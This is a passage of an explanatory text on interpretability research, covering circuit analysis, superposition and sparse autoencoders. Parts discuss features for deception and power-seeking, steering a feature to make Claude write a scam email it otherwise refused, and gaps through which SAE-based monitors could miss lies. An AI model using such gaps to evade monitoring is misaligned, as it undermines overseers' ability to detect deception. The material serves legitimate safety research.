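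They measured success by the difference between the model's scores for the right and wrong names, before the model converts scores into probabilities. The average difference was 3.56. A difference of that size makes the right name about 35 times as likely as the wrong one (*e*^3.56 ≈ 35). The right name had the higher score in 99.3% of sentences.

The researchers searched backwards from the output, using a method they call path patching. For each head, they ran the model on the original sentence but replaced the head's direct contribution to the output with its contribution from a similar sentence containing three unrelated names. If the score difference fell sharply, the head was carrying information that the task needed. They then looked for the heads that influenced those heads, and so on.

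They also had to refine ablation. Setting a head's output to zero gave noisy results, perhaps because later parts of the model rely on its average output. They instead replaced the output with its average over sentences with the same structure and three random names, which keeps the information that a name is at this position but removes which name it is.

The circuit they found has 26 heads in seven groups, and its main steps follow the simple method quite closely:

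1. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John" and signal that the name has occurred before, and where.
2. At the final "to", S-inhibition heads (S for subject) pick up this signal and steer the next heads away from "John".
3. Name-mover heads attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and copy it to the output.

Separate tests supported these labels. In one, the researchers calculated what a name-mover head would write if it attended only to a given name. That name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Some induction heads also take part, but here their output marks the position of the first "John" and is not used to predict the next word. A label that is correct for a head on one kind of text can therefore be misleading on another.

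### How much the circuit explained

Wang and colleagues never ablated the MLPs. When they ablated everything else outside the circuit, the score difference stayed within 0.46 of its original value. They describe this as 87% of the model's performance.

The figure is less conclusive than it sounds. The researchers expected the behaviour to collapse when they removed all the name-mover heads, but the score difference fell by only 5% because other heads, which had not been doing this job, took over. The researchers added eight of these "backup" heads to the circuit. They suspect that the backups exist because training randomly switched off parts of the model, which encourages redundancy, but they didn't test this.

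Redundancy of this kind means that a circuit can reproduce a behaviour and still be incomplete. Wang and colleagues therefore proposed a stricter test. If the circuit *C* really contains everything in the model *M* that matters, then removing any set of heads *K* from both should leave them performing about equally well:

|*F*(*C* without *K*) − *F*(*M* without *K*)| should be small,

where *F* is the average score difference. The circuit passed when they chose *K* at random or removed one whole group of heads. It failed when they searched for the worst *K* head by head. The largest gap was 3.09, nearly as large as the original score difference of 3.56. A simpler circuit without the backup heads, or the heads that lower the right name's score, came within 0.1 of the full model on the ordinary measure, closer than the 26-head circuit did. The percentage of performance that a circuit recovers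 is clearly not enough to choose between rival explanations.

But the circuit did help predict a mistake. If the model works by discarding the repeated name, repeating both names should cause errors. The researchers inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", so that both names had appeared twice before the model had to predict who received the milk. The model now rated "John", the wrong answer, as more likely 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the inserted sentence mentioned John instead, the model became slightly more accurate, so the extra length didn't cause the errors. Sharkey and colleagues count predicting behaviour on new inputs as part of understanding, and by that standard this is real understanding. However, Wang and colleagues admit that someone could have found the same trick without the circuit.

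The MLPs remain a large gap in the explanation. The model could usually still do the task with any one of them removed, but not with all the MLPs after the first layer removed. The task is still a standard test bed, though. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses it partly because success is easy to score and researchers can compare new findings with a circuit they already know.

### Trying it on Chinchilla

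GPT-2 small was tiny even in 2022. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023), Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues tried the same kind of analysis on Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion weights. They studied only how the model finds the letter next to the correct answer in a multiple-choice question, not how it identifies that answer. Smaller versions of Chinchilla couldn't find the letter. The version with 7 billion weights scored 26% when it had to give a letter, about the same as guessing, whereas the large one scored 68%.

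Chinchilla has 80 layers, each with 64 heads and one MLP, for a total of 5,200 components. Each component adds its output to the residual stream, so the final score for "B" is the sum of their contributions, apart from a rescaling step. The researchers could calculate all of these contributions from a single run. They found that 45 components (32 heads and 13 MLPs) supplied 80% of the positive contributions to the correct letter's score.

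To test whether these components mattered, the researchers took two questions with different correct letters and copied the components' activations from one run into the other. Copying all 45 together recovered almost all of the model's performance. Individually, the two components with the largest direct contributions had a much smaller overall effect, and the researchers had no satisfying explanation for this.

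The researchers had found the important parts, but working out what information they carried was harder. Some heads attended directly to the correct letter, and the researchers could compress each signal these heads used into three dimensions without losing performance on normal questions. The signals seemed to represent something like "the second item in a list". But when the researchers replaced A, B, C and D with random letters, this explanation accounted for only part of the heads' behaviour. A discussion under Nanda's summary of *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* suggests a plausible reason. If the second option is nearly always B, training does little to make the model distinguish "second item" from "labelled B", and it may use both.

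Nanda, a co-author, wrote that nothing fundamental broke at this scale, although the engineering was painful and the project was a "many month manual slog". He guessed that such mechanisms are messy in small models too. More recent evidence also suggests that size isn't the main difficulty. *Architecture, Not Scale* compares circuits in two families of language models, Pythia and Qwen2.5, and finds that how concentrated a circuit is depends more on the design of the attention layers than on the number of weights.

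Still, the Chinchilla study covered only the last steps of one narrow skill and did not explain how the model determined the answer. Each skill took several months to analyze, so mapping a whole model this way was impractical.

### A neuron for cat faces and cars

Besides being laborious, the method assumed that each neuron had one meaning, and many had several. In 2017, *Feature Visualization* had already shown that the images for neuron 55 in layer 4e of InceptionV1 included cats, foxes and cars. Olah and colleagues later described the neuron as responding to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. They considered whether these shared a subtle property, such as a shape, and concluded that they didn't. The visualisations showed whiskers and furry legs in some images and shiny car fronts in others.

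A neuron that responds to several seemingly unrelated things is polysemantic. Such neurons make the weights much harder to interpret. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, the single weight between them represents 25 possible connections, which researchers can't examine separately.

Another circuit suggested why this happens. The car detector in layer 4c responds only to cars, but in the next layer the network seemed to spread the car feature over several neurons that mainly detected dogs. Olah and colleagues called this superposition and thought it let the network save neurons for more important uses. Cammarata later rejected that interpretation in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. As long as dogs and cars rarely appear together, later layers can distinguish which of them activated the neurons, but a photograph of a dog in a car would be difficult.

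The problem seemed much worse in language models. Amodei recalls that his colleagues at Anthropic found some neurons with clear meanings, but that the vast majority were an "incoherent pastiche" of words and concepts, which blocked progress for a while. Switching from neurons to attention heads doesn't solve the problem, since heads can also perform several functions. Sharkey and colleagues divide reverse engineering into breaking a network into parts, describing the parts and testing the descriptions. Researchers had put most of their effort into describing and testing, but they seemed to have started with the wrong parts.

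### The superposition hypothesis

A space with *n* dimensions can hold only *n* directions that are all at right angles to each other, but the number that can be almost at right angles grows exponentially with *n*. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks use these nearly perpendicular directions to represent more features than they have neurons, though overlap between the directions causes some false readings.

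*Toy Models of Superposition* tests whether a network would really learn to do this. The toy model receives a list *x* of *n* made-up features. Each is absent (zero) with probability *S*, and otherwise has a random strength between 0 and 1. The model has to compress the list into a smaller number of dimensions, *m*, and then reconstruct it:

*h* = *Wx*

*x′* = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*h* + *b*)

Each column of *W* is the direction for one feature. Multiplying *h* by *W*ᵀ gives the dot product of *h* with each direction, *b* shifts the results up or down, and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Training adjusts *W* and *b* to reduce the squared differences between *x* and *x′*, with more weight on the more important features.

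Without the ReLU, the model learns the *m* most important features and ignores the rest, however rare the features are. With the ReLU, the result depends on how often features are active. When they are always active, the model still represents only *m* of them. As they become rarer, it begins to represent more than *m*, first as pairs pointing in opposite directions and then in more elaborate arrangements. Five equally important features in two dimensions, each active 5% of the time, form a regular pentagon.

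### Five features in two dimensions

The pentagon is small enough to work through by hand. Its five features, A, B, C, D and E, have directions of length 1, spaced 72 degrees apart. The dot product of two directions is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 0.31 for neighbours and −0.81 for non-neighbours. To read out a feature, the model takes the dot product, subtracts 0.31 (so *b* = −0.31) and sets negative results to zero.

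| Feature | Only A active: dot product | Only A active: final reading | A and C active: dot product | A and C active: final reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.19 | 0 |
| B | 0.31 | 0 | 0.62 | 0.31 |
| C | −0.81 | 0 | 0.19 | 0 |
| D | −0.81 | 0 | −0.50 | 0 |
| E | 0.31 | 0 | −0.50 | 0 |

When only A is active, the model recovers it and nothing else. The subtraction removes the false readings for A's neighbours, and the ReLU sets negative readings to 0. A comes out as 0.69 instead of 1, but lengthening the directions to 1.2 and subtracting 0.45 brings it to about 1 while keeping the others at 0. Trained models make this kind of adjustment.

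When A and C are both active, the result is badly wrong. Each has a dot product of 1 with itself and −0.81 with the other, which leaves 0.19, and the subtraction wipes that out. B lies between them and picks up 0.31 from each. The model therefore reports B, which is absent, and misses both features that are present. (Neighbours cause no such trouble. If A and B are active, each reads 1.31 − 0.31 = 1.)

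Superposition, as in the pentagon, helps only when features are rarely active at the same time. The alternative is to give two features a dimension each and always guess the average for the other three. Suppose each feature is either absent or active at strength 1, independently of the others. If each is active 5% of the time, 90% of inputs with any active feature have just one, and the average squared error, summed over the five features, is about 0.04 for the pentagon and 0.14 for the alternative. If each is active half the time, several are usually active together, and the errors are about 1.47 for the pentagon and 0.75 for the alternative.

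Language seems to have many features that rarely occur. Most people with a modest public profile are mentioned less than once in a million tokens, so a neuron dedicated to one of them would be inactive nearly all the time.

The pentagon also shows how a polysemantic neuron could arise. Suppose the two dimensions are two neurons, and A points along the first. The first neuron then has an activation of 1 for A and 0.31 for B or E. Someone who looked only at its strongest examples would call it an A detector and miss the other two features. In a larger toy model that had to calculate absolute values, many neurons had one main feature with a large weight and others with smaller weights. The strongest examples for such a neuron seem to show a single feature, while the weaker ones are a mixture. Researchers have seen the same pattern in real language models, which is a good reason to distrust labels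 based only on strong activations.

The toy model doesn't prove that real networks use superposition to the same extent. Its designers knew its artificial features in advance, whereas nobody has a list of a language model's features. *Toy Models of Superposition* treats superposition as likely to carry over to real networks, and the neat geometry as much less certain to.

One response to superposition is to train models without it. A penalty on activations is enough to do this in the toy models, but it makes them less accurate, and the loss of accuracy could be substantial in a large language model. Another response is to leave the model as it is and search its activations afterwards for the overlapping directions, as sparse autoencoders attempt to do.

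## Finding features automatically with sparse autoencoders

Anthropic tried both responses to superposition, and the first, building models without it, failed. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes models in which only one neuron could be active at a time. That rules out superposition, but the neurons still had several meanings.

A small calculation shows why. Suppose a model has a single neuron that is either on or off. Four equally common features, A to D, occur one at a time, and each predicts a different next token. If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts A's token perfectly but has to guess among three tokens the rest of the time. Its average loss, the prediction error that training reduces, is ¾ × ln 3 ≈ 0.82. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2 ≈ 0.69. Training therefore pushes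 the model toward the neuron with two meanings.

The other response was the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that learns to rewrite the first network's activations as a sum of a few features from a long list called the dictionary.

Cammarata chose to study curves and then spent months on ten neurons. An SAE instead produces thousands or millions of candidate features at once, including some that nobody would have thought to look for. People still decide which layer to study, how long the dictionary should be and how strongly to favour short sums, and these choices matter a great deal. Most of the human work is now finding out what the candidates mean and whether the model uses them.

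### The algorithm

1. Run the language model on a large amount of text and save its activations at one place, such as the residual stream halfway through. Each token gives one vector, *x*.
2. Encode the vector. For each entry *i* in the dictionary, take the dot product of *x* with an encoder direction *e*ᵢ, add a bias *b*ᵢ, and set negative results to zero. The result, *f*ᵢ, is the activation of feature *i*.
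3. Decode it. Multiply each feature's own direction, *d*ᵢ, by its activation and add up the results to get a reconstruction, *x̂*.
4. Measure the reconstruction error, add a penalty for using features, and adjust the SAE's weights slightly to reduce the total.
5. Repeat for millions or billions of vectors.

In symbols:

*f*ᵢ = ReLU(*e*ᵢ · *x* + *b*ᵢ)

*x̂* = *c* + Σ *f*ᵢ*d*ᵢ

loss = |*x* − *x̂*|² + *λ* Σ *f*ᵢ|*d*ᵢ|

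Here *c* is a fixed offset that the SAE also learns, and *λ* sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty includes |*d*ᵢ|, the length of the feature's direction, because the SAE could otherwise avoid it without changing the reconstruction, by making every *f*ᵢ tiny and every *d*ᵢ long.

The penalty is essential because, when the dictionary has more directions than the activations have dimensions, countless combinations add up to the same vector. The penalty selects one by favoring short sums. Finding the shortest sum is NP-hard, so no known method does it quickly in every case. Bricken and colleagues chose the SAE partly because it is weaker than other methods. The language model can't solve NP-hard problems between layers either, so a stronger method might find features that the model can't access.

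### A small case

In a simple example, activations have two dimensions and the dictionary has three directions, (1, 0), (0.6, 0.8) and (0, 1). The encoder uses the same directions and has no biases. For the activation (3.2, 3.9), the dot products with these directions are 3.2, 5.04 and 3.9.

A common variant, the TopK SAE, keeps only the *k* largest of these and sets the rest to zero. With *k* = 1, it keeps 5.04 and reconstructs the activation as 5.04 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3.02, 4.03). The squared error is about 0.05, or 0.2% of the activation's squared length, so a single feature and its value closely approximate the vector.

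Training would find the direction (0.6, 0.8) if many activations, such as (3, 4), lay along it. An SAE with only horizontal and vertical directions can reconstruct (3, 4) perfectly, but it needs feature activations of 3 and 4, which add up to 7. With the diagonal direction, it needs a single feature activation of 5. If *λ* is 0.1, the penalty is then 0.5 instead of 0.7, so training moves a direction onto the diagonal.

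The penalty also makes every active feature slightly too weak. In this case, the loss is lowest at an activation of 4.95, not 5. TopK avoids this because it needs no penalty, but it activates the same number of features for every token, however complicated the text is. BatchTopK fixes only the average number across many tokens, and JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each feature.

An SAE is trained only on the model's activations, without information about what the text means or what the model does next. This is a limitation because, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out, no method based on reconstruction alone can reliably separate two features that always occur together.

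### The first dictionaries

*Towards Monosemanticity* applied the method to a one-layer language model with 512 MLP neurons. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries ranging from 512 to 131,072 features on 8 billion activation vectors, and studied one with 4,096 features in detail.

One of its features responds to Arabic script. Arabic makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active. That share rises from 25% when the feature is barely active to 98% when it is strongly active. The feature misses some Arabic, such as the prefix "al-", which activates a second Arabic feature instead. Removing the feature made the model worse at predicting Arabic characters. The researchers found no equivalent neuron. They checked the 20 strongest examples for every neuron and found Arabic only once, for a neuron whose other examples were mostly English.

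They had picked this feature because it was easy to check. To judge typical features, one of the paper's authors rated features and neurons without knowing which were which, using examples from the whole range of activation strengths, not just the top. A score above 8 meant quite interpretable, and 0 meant the rater couldn't form a hypothesis. The median was 12 for features and 0 for neurons. This is a large difference, though it rests on one person's ratings of 162 features and neurons.

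The dictionary also contained a feature that probably no one would have thought to look for. The model had three features for base64, a code for writing computer data as letters and digits. One fired mostly on letters and another on digits. The third seemed to follow no rule until the researchers noticed that it fired on strings that decoded to ordinary text.

### Millions of features in Claude 3 Sonnet

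A one-layer model stores very little knowledge, and many people doubted that the method would work on a large model. In May 2024, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) reported results for Claude 3 Sonnet, which Anthropic's customers were using at the time. The researchers trained three SAEs on the residual stream at the middle layer. On a typical token, fewer than 300 features were active.

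| Features in dictionary | Share never active in 10 million tokens | Features for San Francisco |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | about 2% | 1 |
| 4,194,304 | about 35% | 2 |
| 33,554,432 | about 65% | 11 |

The features that never activate are "dead". They leave the largest dictionary with about 12 million working features.

Many of the features were more abstract than those in the small model. One fired on the misspelt variable "rihgt" in Python, C and Scheme, but not on the same typo in an English sentence. It also fired on division by zero and other coding mistakes. When the researchers forced it to a high value, the model produced a false error message for correct code. When they forced it to a strongly negative value, the model responded to code containing a bug with the output that the corrected code would have produced.

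Templeton and colleagues had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate how well the descriptions of four simple features fitted about 1,000 activations of each feature. Strong activations matched the descriptions closely and weak ones less so. In a separate comparison, 100 random features were clearly easier to interpret than 100 random neurons. For 82% of the features they checked, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3 with the feature, so the SAE was not just rediscovering neurons.

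These tests mostly check whether the concept is present when the feature fires. They give much less evidence about whether the feature fires whenever the concept is present, which Templeton and colleagues found hard to measure. The second question matters more for a screening test, where a feature that fails to fire means a missed case.

### Golden Gate Claude

The best-known feature responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. It fires on the bridge's name in several languages and on photographs of it, although the SAE was trained only on activations from text. Templeton and colleagues held the feature at ten times its highest natural value while the model wrote. When asked about its physical form, Claude then replied "I am the Golden Gate Bridge" instead of giving its normal answer that it has none. According to an event page, *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, Anthropic let the public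 talk to this version for a while, and OpenAI used SAEs on GPT-4 a month after Anthropic's paper.

The experiment is better evidence than it may seem, because the researchers named the feature by looking at text on which it fired, then predicted what it would do in conversations where it would normally be inactive. A feature that fired when the bridge was mentioned but affected nothing later in the model would have failed this test.

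The experiment shows that the direction can make the model talk about the bridge. However, a value ten times the natural maximum never occurs in ordinary use, so the experiment doesn't show how much the model relies on the direction at normal strength.

The feature's name may also be too specific. *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity* estimates by eye, from a graph in the original paper, that fewer than 10% of the feature's activations are about the bridge. The rest are weaker and include responses to other bridges and San Francisco landmarks. The pentagon's first neuron had the same problem. Templeton and colleagues reply, in effect, that the strongest activations affect the model most and that very weak ones may mean little. That seems reasonable for steering, but it is less reassuring for detection, where a weak activation could be the only signal.

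### Features for deception and other dangers

The dictionaries also contained features for security holes in code, backdoors, racism, flattery, deception, seeking power, and hiding one's strength while biding one's time. The backdoor feature also fired on photographs of hidden cameras. Many of these features changed the model's behaviour when turned up. With the unsafe code feature set to five times its maximum, Claude wrote a program that reserved one byte too little memory. With a flattery feature turned up, it called "Stop and smell the roses" a brilliant new saying by the user instead of explaining that the phrase is old. According to Anthropic's public summary, a feature that normally fires on scam emails could get Claude to write one, which it otherwise refused to do.

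A feature for deception does not make Claude deceptive, because a model could use such a feature just to summarise *Othello*. Templeton and colleagues say that the existence of these features should not change anyone's view of how dangerous the model is, and that it is more useful to ask when the features activate. They add that the features are only plausibly useful for safety, that the dictionary is incomplete, and that they have no rigorous way to tell whether its features capture the model's real computations.

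Some critics thought the paper still oversold its results. Casper had published ten predictions about it two weeks earlier, and in *EIS XIII* (2024) judged that it fulfilled three. Casper praised the experiments but called them cherry-picked demonstrations. In Casper's view, the researchers had chosen features that worked well and shown that they worked, but had not first named a change they wanted to make or compared SAEs with simpler ways of making it. Casper also suspected "safety washing", meaning research that makes a company look safe without making its products safer.

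Readers who replied to Casper defended the paper for testing whether the method worked on a large model, an important question that outsiders could not have tested themselves. They added that Anthropic had said plainly that much remained to be done. Casper accepted that Anthropic had said so, but thought that sentences such as "Sparse autoencoders produce interpretable features for large models" had helped to mislead people in government, some of whom had heard that the problem was solved. Another reader looked at a feature for the risk of AI escaping human control and found clearly relevant text among its weakest activations. If that is common, no activation threshold will separate real cases from noise.

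The criticism about comparisons was fair, and later work began to address it. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) describes the original steering experiments as qualitative and follows them with a study of social biases. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) found features that lead a model to refuse requests. Steering with them made the model more resistant to jailbreaks but lowered its scores on several benchmarks unrelated to refusal, so a feature can evidently affect much more than its label describes.

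### Features that split

As dictionaries grow, one broad feature often splits into several narrower ones, which researchers call feature splitting. In the one-layer model, the dictionary with 512 features had one for base64, and the dictionary with 4,096 had three. Another dictionary had over a hundred features that responded mainly to the word "the", each in a different setting, such as mathematical prose.

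Bricken and colleagues suggested an explanation. There may be an ideal set of features that an unlimited dictionary would find, in which similar features have similar directions. A smaller dictionary would then summarize this set, and its exact size wouldn't matter much. They also noticed that features sometimes merged as well as split, so the pattern wasn't a simple tree.

Splitting could leave gaps in a scan. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) describes an example from earlier research in which a dictionary has one feature for words that start with "L" and another for the token "lion". The general feature may then not activate on "lion", because the specific one already covers it and training discourages using both. Similarly, a general feature for lying might not activate on some kinds of lie. Someone who monitored only that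 feature would miss those lies, and couldn't tell from its label that it excluded them.

### Blue squares and Einstein

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested the idea that there is an ideal set of features. They define canonical units as unique, complete and indivisible. Enumerative safety, the plan to check a model by examining all its features, seems to need units that are close to canonical.

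Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes separately. A dictionary of six features could have one for each colour and each shape, and a blue square would activate two of them. A larger dictionary of nine could have one for each combination, and a blue square would activate only one. The sparsity penalty is lower for the second dictionary. In the small case above, if (1, 0) means blue and (0, 1) means square, the penalty is 5 for the diagonal feature and 7 for the two separate ones. The SAE will therefore tend to learn a "blue square" feature whether or not the model has any such unit.

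The researchers first checked whether small dictionaries were complete. They trained eight SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 small, with between 768 and 98,304 features, and added features from larger dictionaries to smaller ones. Adding a feature should improve the reconstruction if it brings new information and worsen it if the smaller dictionary already has that information. A feature usually helped if its cosine similarity to every feature in the smaller dictionary was below 0.7. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.) When they compared the two smallest dictionaries, 657 of the 1,536 features in the larger one had no close counterpart in the smaller. One of these responded to the phrase "make sure".

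Next they checked whether features from a large dictionary could be broken into smaller ones. They took the 49,152 directions from one SAE and trained a second SAE on them, with 2,304 features. The direction for Albert Einstein split into features for science, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. To test whether such breakdowns made sense, they gave a language model descriptions of a feature's parts and asked it to pick that feature from five options. It chose correctly 73% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing.

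The parts also resembled features that ordinary SAEs of a similar size had found directly. Making a dictionary larger therefore adds missing features but also combines existing ones, so no size gives a complete list of indivisible features.

This is good evidence against the hope that a big enough dictionary would find canonical units, but the second SAE accounted for only 55% of the variation among the directions, so a large part of "Einstein" may not be made up of science, fame and Germany. Leask and colleagues also studied only two fairly small models, and their dictionaries were much smaller than Anthropic's. They don't claim that canonical units can't exist. They advise trying several sizes and using whichever suits the task, which is sensible for steering a model but doesn't help much with making a full list of its features.

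### The same data, a different start

A number called the seed determines an SAE's random starting weights. If the features are properties of the model being studied, SAEs trained with different seeds should learn roughly the same dictionary.

Paulo and Belrose trained two TopK SAEs, each with 32,768 features, on the sixth MLP layer of Pythia-160M, a small open model. They trained both on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, changing only the random seed. They then used a standard algorithm to pair each feature in one SAE with a feature in the other, maximizing the pairs' overall similarity. They counted a feature as shared if matching by encoder directions and matching by decoder directions gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both cases.

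Only 42% of the features were shared, and only 30% for a dictionary of 131,000 features from the larger model Llama 3 8B. Across nine dictionaries trained on the small model from different seeds, about 35% of the features in one dictionary appeared in none of the other eight. That share fell slowly as seeds were added and seemed unlikely to reach zero.

The unshared features had worse descriptions on average than the shared ones, but many had good descriptions. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.87 out of 1, compared with an average of 0.72. Any single run therefore misses many features that a person would find meaningful.

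These results seem to conflict with *Towards Monosemanticity*. Bricken and colleagues compared dictionaries from two separately trained one-layer models, which is a harder test than changing only the SAE's seed. They matched each feature with the one in the other model that was active on the same tokens. The median correlation was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons, which they took as a sign that features are more than artefacts of the method.

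Differences in method explain part of the gap. Bricken and colleagues compared when features fire and allowed several features to have the same best match, whereas Paulo and Belrose compared directions and required each match to be unique. Paulo and Belrose also found more overlap with the older ReLU design, which both Anthropic papers used. They cite earlier studies in which more than 90% of features recurred in GPT-2, but those studies used smaller dictionaries. In Paulo and Belrose's own experiments, a larger dictionary lowered the overlap and longer training raised it. The 30% figure may not apply to the 34 million features from Claude, but nothing suggests that a dictionary of that size would be stable.

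Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations, not a list of the features that the model "truly" uses. Two different dictionaries can both reconstruct the activations well, just as "blue" plus "square" and "blue square" describe the same object. Both may contain the same information, but a particular named feature could appear with one seed and not with another. This was still a concern in October 2026. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) warns that an SAE's functional behaviour does not guarantee that its features are reproducible, and *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) reports hidden redundancy and multiple meanings among SAE features.

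### Features from a network that has learned nothing

Random networks, the language-model version of the dead salmon, provide a further test. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on three kinds of copies with random weights. They randomized every weight in the first kind, randomized everything except the trained token vectors in the second, and used the model from before training as the third.

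A language model wrote a description of each of 100 features from each SAE. A model then used each description to judge whether the marked tokens in pieces of text were marked correctly. In many settings, the scores for trained and random models were similar, and for the largest model they overlapped.

As a control, the researchers gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared. The scores fell to about the level of guessing, so the scoring method did not give high scores to everything.

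That control suggests that the SAEs were finding traces of individual words in the random models. As in the BERT experiments, a consistent trace of each word survives the random layers. An SAE can pick out the trace of "nature" as a feature, and the description "the word nature" will score very well. Heap and colleagues found that features from random models did tend to fire on one or a few tokens. In trained models, features fired on a wider range of tokens in later layers, as one would expect if they were becoming more abstract. The standard score doesn't reflect this difference.

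Bricken and colleagues ran a similar check in 2023 by shuffling the weights of their one-layer model. They too found many features for single tokens, such as "nature", but they could make little sense of the others and concluded that training had created a richer structure. Heap and colleagues agree that the scores separate trained from random models fairly well when the models are small. The gap narrows in larger models, which people most want to scan.

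*Towards Monosemanticity* gave a good reply to the random-network result in advance. An SAE is trained without information about what the later layers do with the activations. If removing the Arabic feature damages the prediction of Arabic, or turning up the bridge feature makes the model talk about the bridge, the SAE can't have picked this up from patterns in the text alone. Heap and colleagues do not dispute this. They say that SAEs may still find something real in trained models, but that a high average score is not enough to prove it.

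Successful steering shows that a direction affects the model's output, but not whether the direction is one of the model's own units or a mixture that the SAE put together. For example, pushing a model along a "blue square" direction would make it write about blue squares even if it stored colour and shape separately.

### How researchers use SAEs in 2026

By 2026, Anthropic was using SAEs mainly to investigate behaviour that had already caused concern. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, write that researchers usually start with a transcript of worrying behaviour, look at which features were active, and pick out the important ones, such as distress or awareness of being tested. They can then use those features as probes to monitor other transcripts, or trace how the features influenced the answer. Researchers had originally hoped for something close to the reverse, with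 the scan coming first and revealing faults that did not show in the model's behaviour.

The practical difficulty is the number of feature activations to examine. If 300 features are active on each token, a 1,000-token reply produces 300,000 activations, many of which concern punctuation, grammar or exact word choice. For the system card of Claude Opus 4.6, which reports on the model's abilities and risks, researchers used contrasting prompts to narrow the list, but the work remained unwieldy.

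Der and colleagues tried a simple alternative, the turn-averaged SAE, which is trained on the average of the residual stream over all the tokens in one turn of a conversation. A whole reply therefore produces only one set of active features. They tested this on the middle layer of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model, with a large collection of real conversations. In one of these, a user asked for the highest number below 100 that doesn't contain a 9, and the model answered 95 instead of 88. The strongest features in an ordinary SAE were about digits and arithmetic, while the strongest feature in the turn-averaged SAE was about wrong answers to number puzzles.

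Claude Sonnet 4.6 compared the features from an ordinary SAE with those from a turn-averaged one on a larger set of turns. Given only a list of features, it picked the right turn out of ten 95% of the time with the ordinary SAE and 74% with the turn-averaged one, because ordinary features often reveal particular words. When asked which list described the turn more completely, it chose the turn-averaged features 77% of the time. Anthropic presents this as early work, comparable to a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting.

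Averaging suits properties that last for a whole reply, such as a tone or a mistaken line of reasoning, but is less suited to brief ones. A direction with a strength of 10 on five tokens out of 1,000, and zero elsewhere, averages 0.05, so averaging could easily miss a single deceptive sentence in a long, otherwise honest answer.

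## Describing features and tracing circuits by machine

A sparse autoencoder produces unlabelled directions, so somebody still has to find out what each feature responds to. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used a dictionary of 30 million features for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model. At one minute per feature, describing them all would take 500,000 hours, or about 250 years for one person working 2,000 hours a year. One minute is optimistic, given that Cammarata and his colleagues spent months on ten curve detectors. The next model would need a new dictionary, and its features would have to be described from scratch.

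### One language model describes another

Cammarata later had the idea of giving this job to GPT-4. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, used it to describe all 307,200 MLP neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older and much smaller OpenAI model. For each neuron, the method works like this:

1. Run GPT-2 XL on many short texts and pick out those that activate the neuron most.
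2. Show GPT-4 these texts, with the activation on each token, and ask for a short description of what the neuron responds to.
3. Give a second copy of GPT-4 the description, but not the activations, and ask it to predict the neuron's activation on each token of a text.
4. Score the description by the correlation between the predicted and real activations. A score of 1 means that they rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means that they are unrelated.

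An invented neuron responds to French cities and has two candidate descriptions. The test sentence is "On Tuesday Ada flew from Paris to Rome", and each word counts as one token.

| | On | Tuesday | Ada | flew | from | Paris | to | Rome | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 | |
| Prediction from "names of cities" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0.65 |
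| Prediction from "French cities" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

With *a* for the real activations, *p* for the predictions and a bar for an average, the score is

*r* = Σ(*a* − *ā*)(*p* − *p̄*) / √(Σ(*a* − *ā*)² × Σ(*p* − *p̄*)²)

For "names of cities", this is 60 / √(56 × 150) ≈ 0.65. Predicting 10 instead of 8 for Paris doesn't lower the score, because correlation ignores scale. But if Ada had flown from Paris to Lyon, and the neuron had fired equally on both, both descriptions would have scored 1. The test can expose an overly broad description only if the text contains something that fits the description but doesn't activate the neuron.

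A high correlation also doesn't show that the description captures what matters to the model. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, a set of university class notes, explain OpenAI's stricter alternative. The researchers replace the neuron's real activations with the predicted ones, and measure how much the model's output changes compared with replacing them by a constant average:

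score = 1 − (change with predicted activations) / (change with average activation)

This took too much computation to use on every neuron, so the project relied mostly on correlation, which seemed a reasonable substitute. Human raters also tended to prefer the descriptions with higher scores.

### Few neurons had good descriptions

OpenAI found over 1,000 neurons, about 0.3% of the total, whose descriptions scored at least 0.8, but most of these neurons were not very interesting. The vast majority of descriptions scored poorly. Scores were lower in later layers and fell sharply when the model under study was larger, which is a problem for scanning large models. GPT-4 wrote worse descriptions than people did, although asking it to think of counterexamples and revise its descriptions helped.

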